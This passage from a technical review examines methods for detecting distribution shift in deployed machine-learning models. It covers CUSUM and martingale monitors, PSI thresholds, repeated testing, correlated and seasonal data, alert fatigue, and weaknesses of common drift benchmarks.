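In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran such a monitor on simulated patients to detect when a model's errors start to fall more heavily on one group. For each window of 1,200 patients, they calculated the gap in error rates between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The gap is the larger of two differences, one in the share of sick patients the model flags and one in the share of healthy patients it flags.

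Both shares depend on who was actually sick, so this monitor needs outcome labels and is not a shift detector in the sense used here. In a real hospital, its detection delay would add to the wait for outcomes. Its behavior is still relevant because a CUSUM on label-free statistics would have the same problems with thresholds and baselines.

The team simulated 16 diseases in each of three cohorts, which gave 48 runs. Each run began with eight windows for estimating the baseline and 12 more without a change. A shift then gradually lowered the model's scores for sick patients in the disadvantaged group by up to 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The alarm threshold was a multiple of the standard deviation in the baseline windows.

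| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay in windows | Runs with a false alarm | False alarms in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 11 | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 5 | 27 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 3 | 11 |

The highest threshold eliminated false alarms only in a separate check with six runs. In that check, the average delay rose to 5.25 windows, and the monitor missed two of the six shifts at every threshold.

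Roy and colleagues convert the delay of 2.5 windows into about 3,000 patients. That is probably too low. At the lowest threshold the median delay was zero windows, so a delay of zero apparently means an alarm at the end of the window in which the shift began, when 1,200 patients have already passed. Including them gives about 4,200. At a hospital with 50 such patients a day, that takes 84 days, and for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the alarm would come nearly four months after the shift began. The averages also leave out the shifts the monitor never detected. (A further uncertainty is that 40 windows of 1,200 patients require 48,000 patients, while each simulated cohort had 12,000 per disease. Unless the team generated extra patients for this part, the windows must have shared many of them.)

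At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population can't simply be applied to another. The three cohorts came from the same simulator and differed only by chance, so real hospitals would presumably differ more. This clustering by cohort also makes the 48 runs weaker evidence than they seem, because any inference about a new cohort rests largely on three examples.

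The short baseline probably explains much of this. An average of eight windows typically differs from the true mean by about 0.35 standard deviations, whereas the allowance that pulls the sum down was 0.005, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the eight windows were independent, the baseline would be too low by more than the allowance in nearly two runs out of five, and the sum would then drift upwards without any shift. The cohort with the false alarms did have the lowest and most variable baselines. The estimated standard deviation, which sets the threshold, is also typically wrong by about a quarter with only eight values. The cohort with the missed shifts had the noisiest baseline and therefore the highest thresholds.

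The published average run length of 21 windows for the middle threshold, which is the 576 unchanged windows divided by the 27 false alarms, seems too low. All 27 came from five runs, an average of more than five per run within 12 windows, probably because the sum stayed above the threshold and each window counted as a new alarm. Staff would experience that as one false alarm. Counting only the first alarm in each run gives an average run length of more than 100 windows. If the sum was still above the threshold when the real shift began, some of the 40 detections may also have been continuations of earlier false alarms.

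### Guarantees that hold at any time

A monitor designed around an average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. Newer methods with "anytime-valid" guarantees limit the probability that a monitor ever raises one, however long it runs and however often someone checks it.

A monitor can get such a guarantee by betting. It starts with one imaginary dollar and bets, case by case, that something has changed. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so in that case its expected wealth stays at one dollar. By a theorem of Jean Ville from 1939, the probability that its wealth ever reaches 100 dollars is then at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

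Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on a version called a conformal test martingale. It works as follows.

1. A score measures how strange each new case is, for example how far the model's prediction was from the truth.
2. The monitor ranks the new score among the earlier ones. The share of scores that are higher is a p-value, and if nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
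3. The monitor bets on the next p-value. If it bets on low values, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

No bet can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5, so reaching 100 dollars takes at least 12 cases even after a drastic shift, and in practice it takes longer. Prinster and colleagues measured the delay on three public datasets after the relation between inputs and answers changed. They compared a monitor with a 1% lifetime false-alarm probability to one with an average run length of 20,000 cases, which applied Shiryaev–Roberts to the same bets.

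| Dataset | Lifetime guarantee | Average run length of 20,000 | Earlier method with a lifetime guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 102 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 156 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 143 | 803 |

The lifetime guarantee increased the delay by 13% to 22%. For a model with 100 cases a day, the version without it would produce a false alarm about every 200 days, so the extra 14 to 34 cases of delay seem well worth it. The earlier method, which tracks the model's error rate directly, was three to five times slower to detect a shift. A rival run-length method took 84 to 100 cases longer when run in batches of 50 than when run case by case. Waiting for a batch to fill would account for only about 25 of those cases on average.

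WATCH adds a way to ignore mild covariate shifts. When the inputs change, it gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, and it raises an alarm only if the model's errors still look unusual after this adjustment. On the medical expenses data, a standard martingale raised an alarm at a harmless shift and the weighted one did not. But the weighted monitor needs the correct answer for every case, and all the delays in the table come from monitors that have it. A second martingale in WATCH uses only the inputs. It starts the adjustment and helps identify the cause of an alarm, and it would react to harmless shifts like any other shift detector.

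These guarantees rest on assumptions that hospital data may not meet. A standard martingale assumes exchangeability, meaning the cases are equally likely in any order. Seasonal changes and repeated visits by the same patient violate this. The weighted version needs accurate weights, and it also assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues left that assumption out of the first four versions of their paper and added it after a counterexample with only three observations. The omission didn't affect their experiments, but a hospital's statistician could easily make the same kind of mistake.

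In the standard version, the monitor adds each new case to the pool it ranks later cases against. A slow shift can therefore become part of the baseline before the monitor has gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm. Much the same happens when a hospital compares each month with the one before.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) offer a lifetime guarantee on false alarms without needing labels from deployment. They train a second model on older labelled cases to predict where the deployed model makes large errors. The monitor tracks the share of new cases that the second model flags, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the share of large errors in deployment exceeds an upper bound on the share in the older data. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, which is like a confidence interval but holds at all times simultaneously.

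The second model can be fairly poor. In tests on four tabular datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still found 40% to 90% of the large errors. The guarantee requires that false flags, cases that look difficult but that the first model handles well, never become more common on average than they were in the older data. If a clinic started to see more patients like this, the condition would fail, and the clinic couldn't tell without labels. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't always hold exactly, but they found only small violations in their experiments.

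The guarantee also does not cover missed shifts. Like any label-free monitor, this one cannot detect a change in outcomes among patients who look the same as before.

Their largest test on natural shifts used American census data. Models were trained on one state's 2014 data to predict high incomes, then applied to data from other states and years. The shift came after 3,300 cases. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and 2% of its alarms were false. Even a small increase in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been minor. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

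Part of the delay comes from averaging over all cases since monitoring began. After 3,300 normal cases and 430 shifted ones, the shifted cases make up only 12% of the average. If the shift had come after 33,000 cases, the same monitor would have needed very roughly three to ten times as many shifted cases to detect it. CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero. A hospital could restart the confidence sequence every year, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

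### The case for making guarantees standard

Dolin and colleagues argue for monitoring clinical AI with tests that have explicit error rates. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe current checks as manual and sporadic. In their proposal, a hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If so, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance it set in advance, and then looks for the patients affected.

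They consider three alternatives. Models that keep learning during use adapt quickly, but they need frequent labels and are hard to regulate because they keep changing. Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability that a shift has happened, but depends on prior assumptions that clinics can rarely justify. They object that conformal martingales assume exchangeability, react only after predictions have become less certain, and can't distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and answers.

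The last two objections don't apply to WATCH, which combines a martingale on the inputs with one on the errors to address those problems. The objection about exchangeability is sound, but patients who return or arrive in clusters also violate the independence that Dolin and colleagues' own tests assume.

A more serious weakness is that the proposal's guarantee covers only one comparison between two periods. Dolin and colleagues mention methods for repeated testing, but leave the trade-off between false alarms and delay to future work. A weekly test with a valid 5% error rate would satisfy their definition and still raise a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. A useful standard would also require an average run length or a lifetime false-alarm probability, and the expected delay at a stated size of shift.

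In the second stage, detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% probability takes about 540 labeled cases in each period. If the hospital tolerates a fall of two percentage points, the test has to show that the loss is larger than that, which takes about 1,500 per period. Many clinics would need months to collect that many labels, and the shift would continue in the meantime.

None of this favors the manual checks that Dolin and colleagues criticize, whose error rates and delays are unknown. But a hospital can learn of some shifts without any test. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that the staff responsible for a model subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, because administrators often announce policy changes in advance. If the staff know the date on which a new laboratory test or record system starts, the detection delay for that change is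 zero.

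## False alarms from repeated tests, seasons and correlated data

The CUSUM delays and run lengths were calculated for a single number with independent observations and a stable baseline. In practice, a monitor may test dozens of input columns every day, on data with weekly and yearly cycles. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulates the repeated tests but leaves out cycles and correlation over time, which can cause more false alarms than chance does.

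### Thirty simulated days without drift

Singh tested five detectors on the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 American census records with 14 columns such as age, occupation and hours worked. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors compared a random batch of records with a fixed reference. The batches came from the reference data, so every alarm was false.

PSI (population stability index) raised an alarm at the usual threshold of 0.2, and the classifier two-sample test raised one when its AUC reached 0.6. KS, MMD and LSDD (least-squares density difference, a relative of MMD) used a nominal 5% significance level. The table shows the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

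| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier test | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200 records and that KS is a reliable default. The conclusion about PSI depends heavily on the set-up, and the one about KS is probably based on a mislabeled test.

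### Why PSI fails on small batches

PSI sorts the values of a column into bins and compares the share of records in each bin:

PSI = sum over bins of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

If nothing has changed and the reference is much larger than the batch, PSI multiplied by the batch size roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, give its degrees of freedom as the number of bins minus one. Singh used ten bins, so the distribution's mean is 9. On a batch of 50 records, PSI therefore averages 9/50 = 0.18 by chance alone, which is nearly the threshold.

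By this approximation, one column exceeds 0.2 on 35% of days with 50 records and on 1.8% of days with 100. With 14 independent columns, at least one would exceed 0.2 on 29.9 of the 30 days with 50 records, which matches the simulation. But the calculation predicts only about 7 days with 100 records, where Singh counted 29, and 0.2 days with 150, where Singh counted 12.2.

The approximation underestimates the false alarm rate for small samples. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal bins and 100 records, PSI reached 0.25 in 0.86% of samples, about three times the predicted rate. Tripling the rate in Singh's case would still give alarms on only about 16 of 30 days.

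Sparse bins probably account for the rest. Singh specifies bins with equal numbers of records, but some census columns can't be divided that way. About 90% of the people in this dataset were born in the United States, and the rest were born in some 40 other countries. If the software gave each country its own bin and replaced the zero in each empty bin with a small number, this column's PSI would average very roughly 0.3 with 100 records and 0.2 with 150 to 200, even without drift. That would fit the decline in alarms well, though the paper doesn't report alarms by column.

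The limit of 200 records is therefore not a general rule, and it also assumes a large reference. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) covers the case where the reference is a sample of size m. PSI then behaves like a chi-squared variable multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). Comparing 200 records from this week with 200 from last week doubles the noise. Even with ten well-filled bins, 14 independent columns would then raise a false alarm on about 22% of days, compared with almost none against a very large reference.

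### What a PSI threshold means

The usual PSI thresholds come from Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use these thresholds without reference to error rates.

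Potgieter and colleagues show that error rates vary widely with sample size. They simulated a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1, again using ten bins. PSI reached the alarm threshold of 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 records but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. The larger samples triggered fewer alarms because their PSI estimates were usually closer to the true value, which is below the threshold.

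That is acceptable if nobody cares about shifts smaller than the threshold, but some large shifts fall below it. A rise in the share of men from 50% to 70% has a PSI of 0.17. With a threshold of 0.2, a monitor with unlimited records would never raise an alarm at this change. An ordinary comparison of two shares detects it with about 100 patients per window.

A team can instead calculate a threshold for its own sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this by simulation. The team draws many samples from the reference proportions, calculates PSI for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% exceed. For ten well-filled bins and n records, the threshold is about 16.9/n, or 0.17 with 100 records and 0.0017 with 10,000. At 10,000 records, the threshold is so low that even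 trivial changes cross it.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a compromise. Their statistic divides the squared change in each bin's share by that bin's reference share and adds up the results. The user first chooses a tolerance, for example five percentage points in any bin. Neither the customary thresholds nor a 5% test requires the user to decide how large a shift matters. The method sets the alarm threshold from the tolerance, the sample size and the number of bins, so that chance variation around a tolerable shift seldom triggers an alarm. But the tolerance can't exceed the share of the smallest bin, and the calculation treats the reference shares as exactly known.

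### Fourteen tests a day

If each of 14 independent columns gets its own 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. That means false alarms on about 15 days out of 30, an average run length of roughly two days. Singh's KS detector, supposedly run this way, had alarms at a rate of less than half a day in 30.

In the paper's tables, the "standard" tests and the Bonferroni-corrected tests have the same counts at every batch size, although according to the text the correction substantially reduced false alarms. The paper also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

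The simplest explanation is that both sets of rows used the level of 0.007. Over all ten batch sizes and five repetitions, each detector ran for 1,500 simulated days. MMD makes one test a day, so at the 5% level it should have raised about 75 false alarms. It raised 9, and LSDD raised 17. At a level of 0.007, with the 100 random relabellings that Singh used, one would expect 10 to 15. KS raised 11. One of the software libraries that Singh lists, alibi-detect, applies its own Bonferroni correction to KS tests by default, and dividing 0.007 by 14 again would also give about 10. (KS tests are also overcautious on columns with few distinct values, such as sex, so the KS count is weaker evidence.)

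A team that follows the paper's advice and runs an uncorrected KS test on each column would expect few false alarms, based on the table, but could get one every other day.

Singh also reports that the correction makes detectors less sensitive, but the table of detection rates includes no corrected tests. The other rates in that table come from batches of 200 records in which age rose gradually over ten days. For a total rise of 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of those days, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74%, the classifier test on 46% and MMD on none. MMD may have missed the shift because the data wasn't rescaled. The dataset has a column of census weights in the hundreds of thousands, and the description of the preprocessing includes no rescaling. If MMD ran on the raw values, a 20-year change in age would hardly affect the distance between two records.

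In theory, the Bonferroni correction requires fairly little extra data for the number of tests it covers. For a comparison of averages, correcting for 14 tests multiplies the data needed for an 80% detection rate by 1.8, and correcting for 20,000 tests multiplies it by about 3.9.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes models at Instagram with more than 20,000 input features. Testing each feature daily at the 5% level, without correction, would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. Tests also multiply when a company monitors each part of its business separately. Uber's *D3 an automated system to detect data drifts* describes a monitor that checks columns by city and app version, because a fault that ruins the data for a few cities may barely change the overall figures. Checking 100 columns in each of 50 cities every day would require 5,000 tests a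 day, each on a small part of the data.

Computing time can be a tighter limit than the amount of data. The corrected significance level for 20,000 tests is 0.0000025, and a test that relabels the data at random needs at least 400,000 relabellings per feature to produce a p-value that small. Shankar and colleagues found such tests too slow for their largest datasets even without this correction.

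*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) has the user set a target false-alarm rate, then chooses checks for each column from the records of earlier runs. According to the paper, even a low rate produces many false alarms across thousands of recurring data pipelines, and each one usually needs a person's attention. With 2,000 pipelines that run daily, a rate of 0.1% means two false alarms a day.

### Data that resemble their neighbours

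Singh drew each batch at random, so its records were independent, but records collected over time are often correlated. A temperature reading resembles the one from an hour earlier, and an inpatient's X-ray resembles the same patient's X-ray from the day before. Each new observation then adds less information than the test assumes, as with the four images of one mammography exam.

Suppose neighbouring observations have a correlation of r, and the correlation falls to r² at two steps, r³ at three, and so on. For a long window, the variance of the average is then larger than for independent data by a factor of

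(1 + r) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the true standard deviation is √3 ≈ 1.73 times what the test assumes. The test raises an alarm at 1.96 assumed standard deviations, which is only 1.13 true ones, so it raises a false alarm 26% of the time.

| Correlation between neighbours | Noise compared with the test's assumption | False-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 5% |
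| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 26% |
| 0.8 | 3.0 times | 51% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 times | 65% |

Larger windows don't lower the false alarm rate, because the true noise and the assumed noise shrink at the same rate. A weekly test with a 26% false alarm rate raises a false alarm about every four weeks instead of every 20.

MMD with random relabelling is just as vulnerable to correlation over time, because relabelling single observations destroys their order. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured this with pairs of samples from the same distribution. Some samples were independent draws, and others came from a Gibbs sampler, which produces each draw by modifying the previous one. With 500 draws per sample and a 5% level, the false-alarm rate was 4% for two independent samples, 53% when one sample came from the Gibbs sampler,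 and 68% when both did.

The formula for averages predicts similar rates. Neighbouring draws in this Gibbs sampler have a correlation of about 0.875, for which the formula gives 49% with one correlated sample and 61% with two. On synthetic sounds that changed slowly over time, the test raised a false alarm at least 96% of the time.

Their remedy, the wild bootstrap, keeps the observations in order and multiplies each one's contribution to MMD by a random number that changes slowly over time, so neighbours get similar multipliers. Repeating this many times shows how much MMD varies by chance in data with that kind of correlation. The false-alarm rate fell to between 5% and 11% on the Gibbs samples, depending on the version, and to between 11% and 15% on the sounds. These rates are much lower but still up to three times the nominal rate. The corrected test also needed more data. It detected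 a real difference between sounds 60% of the time with the smallest samples (300 and 200 observations) and almost always with samples three times as large.

*A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) found the same pattern in a related test for dependence among three series. As correlation over time increased, the false-alarm rate of ordinary relabelling rose far above 5%, while that of the wild bootstrap stayed under control.

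A simpler remedy is to keep only some of the observations. With r = 0.5, keeping every fourth one lowers the false-alarm rate from 26% to about 7%. But this discards information, because 1,000 correlated observations carry as much information as about 333 independent ones, and the 250 that remain carry only as much as about 220.

Block permutation keeps all the data and relabels whole days or weeks instead of single cases. Correlation within a block then doesn't invalidate the test, provided the blocks are nearly independent of each other. But there are few blocks to rearrange. Three weeks of reference data and three weeks of current data can be split by week in only 20 ways, and since swapping the two windows leaves MMD unchanged, only 10 of them give different values. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 10%, so a 5% test could never raise an alarm, however large the shift. Four weeks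 on each side lower the minimum to 2.9%. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 columns, the monitor would need six weeks on each side.

### A summer reference in winter

Suppose a hospital sees 2,000 patients a month, and the share with a respiratory infection cycles smoothly between 10% in July and 20% in January. January's share differs from a July reference by almost nine standard deviations, so a test would raise an alarm at any practical significance level. The alarm would reflect a real change in the patients, but one that happens every year.

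Using the previous month as the reference only moves the false alarms to spring and autumn, when the share changes fastest, by about 2.6 percentage points a month. A 5% test would raise an alarm at a change of that size about 60% of the time. Block permutation doesn't help either, because it assumes that the weeks in both windows are interchangeable, which isn't true of weeks in July and January.

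The obvious way to avoid seasonal false alarms is to compare January with the previous January. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, tested this at Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire service workers. They studied labels for training a model, not a shift detector, but the labels also came from comparing two time windows. The old rule marked a customer as declining if their spending over six months was at most half that of the previous six. The share of customers it marked varied from 2.4% to 9.3% depending on the month of the comparison.

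They tested alternatives on simulated customers whose spending had seasonal patterns of various strengths. The false-alarm column covers customers with no permanent drop in spending, and the last column covers customers whose spending permanently fell by 60%.

| Comparison | Months of history needed | False alarms | Real declines found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months with the previous six | 12 | 9.2% | 82% |
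| Same, after removing a seasonal pattern shared by all customers | 18 | 9.5% | 83% |
| Same, after removing each customer's own pattern | 30 | 0.0% | 90% |
| Twelve months with the previous twelve | 24 | 0.0% | 95% |
| Six months with the same six a year earlier | 18 | 0.0% | 91% |

Almost all of the original rule's false alarms came from seasonal patterns. The false alarm rate was below 0.01% for customers without a seasonal pattern and 27% for those with the strongest pattern. The rule also missed some real declines because a customer's busy season hid them.

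Removing a shared seasonal pattern failed because the simulated customers peaked in different months. A hospital network could make the same mistake by applying one seasonal adjustment to a children's ward and a trauma unit. Separate adjustments worked well in the simulation, where the pattern repeated exactly, but on Field Nation's real data they left about twice as much variation between months as the year-on-year comparison did.

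At Field Nation, the year-on-year rule removed half of the declines flagged among larger customers. After retraining on the new labels, the list of customers for staff to contact shrank from 119 to 79. The old rule may have been right in about 15% of the disagreements between the two rules, because the previous year had itself been poor.

A same-season reference has several costs for a shift detector.

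- A new clinic has to wait a year for its first comparison, and a clinic that replaces its scanner may have to start again.
- One unusual year spoils the next. A hospital that used spring 2020 as its reference for spring 2021 would have compared its patients with the first wave of COVID-19.
- Seasons don't keep to the calendar. In the hospital example, if the winter peak came a month later than the year before, the share of infections would differ by up to 2.6 points between matching months, enough for an alarm about 60% of the time.

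Comparing with the previous year also makes slow changes easier to detect, because a year of change accumulates between the two windows. Islam and Mohammed tested this on Field Nation customers whose yearly spending fell by at least 30% in each of two successive years, and on products sold by Walmart whose yearly sales fell by at least as much. The year-on-year rule raised an alarm in 27% to 41% of the following year's comparisons, and the old rule in 6% to 19%.

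Seasonal adjustment, or detrending, is straightforward for a single number such as the average predicted risk, but it doesn't carry over directly to images such as X-rays. A hospital could instead adjust the detector's output, for example by checking whether this January's MMD from a fixed reference is larger than in earlier Januaries. But three years of records would include only three Januaries, too few to set a 5% threshold without further assumptions.

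### Alerts that engineers silence

Suppose a harmful shift affects a model once a year and the monitor always catches it. With 14 uncorrected tests a day, the monitor would also raise false alarms on about 187 days a year, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Even a correction that holds the daily false alarm rate at 5% would leave about 18 false alarms for each real one, and staff who learn this from experience would have good reason to stop checking them.

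That happened at Meta. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers there used to receive an alert whenever a feature's completeness, the share of records with a value, dropped by more than 30%. So many alerts were false that the engineers silenced them. Some spent months adjusting thresholds, which helped, but the best threshold differed between datasets, and they eventually abandoned the method.

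The KS test also produced many false alarms. The size of the data is a more likely reason than the one Shankar and colleagues give, which is that a few outliers can make the KS gap large. In the standard test, changing 1% of the records can change the gap by at most one percentage point. With a million records in each window, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. They counted such an alarm as false because the model still worked.

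Their replacement, GATE, is designed to raise fewer alarms of this kind. Each day it calculates six statistics for every feature, such as completeness and the average, and expresses each as a deviation from the previous seven days. It then averages the deviations over groups of correlated features. For example, one fault in recording video views might affect separate features for watching 1, 2 and 5 seconds, and GATE treats these as one signal. It then compares the day's results with those of the most similar earlier days on which the model had worked properly.

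The team tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, with thresholds set so that each method detected 90% of the days on which the model's performance dropped. GATE's precision, the share of alarms that were real, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. It was 2.9 times as high on the dataset with fewer failures and 1.3 times as high on the other, where the model failed on about half of all days, so an alarm every day would have been right about half the time.

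These figures rest on little data. Each dataset covered about a month, so the first contained only roughly 5 to 10 failures, depending on the definition. Both came from the same summer, which leaves holidays and yearly seasons untested. Choosing the thresholds also required knowing which days were failures, which a team with a new model wouldn't know.

Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described similar problems, and false alerts were their most common complaint about handling data errors. One engineer spoke of people "getting bombed with these alerts". Another said that colleagues dreaded their 7- or 14-day on-call shifts and that the company was building a second model to reduce the number of alerts. That model would also make errors and need monitoring.

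*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, describes a company that took a different approach, hiring freelancers to label about 20 cases a day. At that rate, it would take 27 days to collect the roughly 540 labels needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. This method is slow, but a new season or a harmless change in the inputs would not trigger an alarm unless the model also made more mistakes.

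## Electricity, gas-sensor and insect data as tests of drift detectors

The ideal test for a drift detector would be a long recording from real use, with the time of each change marked. Researchers who study data streams (data that arrive continuously and in order) have tested detectors on real recordings for more than 20 years, but those recordings almost never include change times, because sensors store only their readings. Many changes also have no clear starting date, such as when households slowly change how they use electricity.

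### Scoring a detector when nobody knows the answer

Because the drift dates are missing, researchers usually test a detector by attaching it to a classifier. The classifier predicts the label of each case, then receives the correct label and learns from it. When the detector raises an alarm, the classifier discards what it has learned and starts again. Researchers run several detectors on the same stream and prefer the one that yields the most accurate classifier.

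This method needs the correct label immediately after every prediction, even if the detector never sees it. It also measures whether restarting the classifier was useful, not whether the data changed. Finding real changes may raise accuracy, but *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) calls it a logical fallacy to conclude from higher accuracy that the detector found any.

### Electricity: a label that repeats itself

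The Electricity dataset covers the power market in New South Wales, Australia, at half-hour intervals from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. By early 2013, more than 40 experiments on concept drift had used the dataset.

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, showed that a classifier can do well on Electricity without learning anything, by always repeating the previous label. The label is "down" 58% of the time, so this method would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²) if successive labels were independent. It is right 85% of the time because the label changes only about once in seven observations, or every three and a half hours. Of the 17 published accuracies that Žliobaitė collected for other methods, 11 were lower than this method's.

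Žliobaitė also calculated what happens with a useless detector that raises alarms at random. The classifier ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label has been most common since the last alarm. With no alarms, it always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every observation, it repeats the previous label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, more random alarms meant higher accuracy. (Žliobaitė adds that with independent labels the accuracy would be 51% however frequent the alarms. That is true only of constant alarms. With none, it would still be 58%, so random alarms would do harm.)

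Albert Bifet addressed the same problem in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). He showed that restarting a classifier at fixed intervals works better than using sophisticated detectors, according to *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024). Gower-Winter and colleagues found much the same on Electricity with naive Bayes, a simple classifier. It was right 76% of the time without restarts and 82% with either of two popular detectors that monitor its errors. Restarting it every 60 observations, or 30 hours, raised that to 86%. The best label-free detectors did only slightly better, at just under 87%.

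The dates of any drifts in the Electricity data are unknown, so researchers can't settle what changed in the market. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), Gordon Ross and colleagues could not tell whether their alarms marked abrupt changes or an accumulation of gradual ones. A 2004 study had shown several abrupt drifts in its model's error rate. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports no abrupt drifts in its model's error rate, which settled at about 14.6%, and suggests that the model may have adapted to the changes. But always predicting the previous label gives almost exactly the same error rate, so this is weak evidence of adaptation. *AIBL* (2026) reports no recovery times for Electricity because nobody has marked the drifts.

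### Gas sensors: drift that gives away the answer

Metal-oxide gas sensors can drift as their surfaces age or as gases from earlier measurements bind to them. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, examined 18,000 laboratory recordings made in a wind tunnel over 16 months with 72 sensors and ten gases. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, and the gas entered the tunnel after 20 seconds.

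The original description of the dataset could be read to mean that the laboratory measured the gases in random order. Dennler and colleagues took the recording times from the file names and found that the laboratory had measured them in separate batches, often weeks apart. The sensors drifted between batches, so each gas had its own typical baseline reading. A simple classifier could identify the gas from the first tenth of a second, before any gas was present, with 94.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

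The standard correction is to subtract each sensor's starting value. That reduced the accuracy at the first moment to chance, but five seconds into the recording, still before the release, it was clearly above chance again. The sensors also drifted within each recording, in ways that differed from batch to batch. The team then selected three gases that the laboratory had measured close together in time. After the same correction, the classifier stayed near the chance level of 33% until the release and rose only to slightly above 60% afterwards. (Part of that weak result may be due to the position of the selected sensors, which probably received less gas.)

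The gas and the state of the sensors nearly always changed together, so a detector's alarm between two batches could mean a different gas (a prevalence shift) or older sensors (a covariate shift), and the recordings aren't enough to tell which. The sensors exposed to the most gas also drifted the most, so the drift itself may depend on what the laboratory measured.

Accuracy is misleading here too. Drift normally makes a classifier worse, but in this dataset it helps if the recordings are split at random into training and test sets, because every batch then appears in both. The same classifier would probably fail if someone measured the gases in a different order. Dennler and colleagues say that randomizing the order would have prevented the problem, and count 17 publications it may affect.

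Drift benchmarks usually use a different gas-sensor dataset, which has 13,910 measurements of six gases. Dennler and colleagues' results may not apply to it, but anyone who uses it in its original order should check the recording times in the same way.

### Insects: temperature as a hidden switch

In *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) set out to create real sensor data with known changes. They used a trap with an optical sensor that measures how insects fly, to identify species that carry disease. Insects beat their wings at different rates at different temperatures, so the same species produces different readings on warm and cool days.

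The team recorded insects at various temperatures, then arranged the recordings by temperature. A jump in temperature produces an abrupt change at a known position. A slow rise produces an incremental change, and mixing in more and more recordings from a second temperature produces a gradual change. The detector and the classifier do not receive the temperature. The team made 11 such streams and published them in a repository of 27 datasets.

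The researchers put real readings in an artificial order, choosing the size and timing of each change, as in the experiments with retinal images. In an outdoor trap, however, the temperature would rise and fall every day.

These streams also contain few changes. One of the main streams for testing detectors has 52,848 observations but only five abrupt changes. If a detector catches all five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 48% to 100%. Lukats and colleagues point out that the temperature changes continuously in the incremental and gradual streams. Any alarm there is arguably correct, so nobody can count false alarms.

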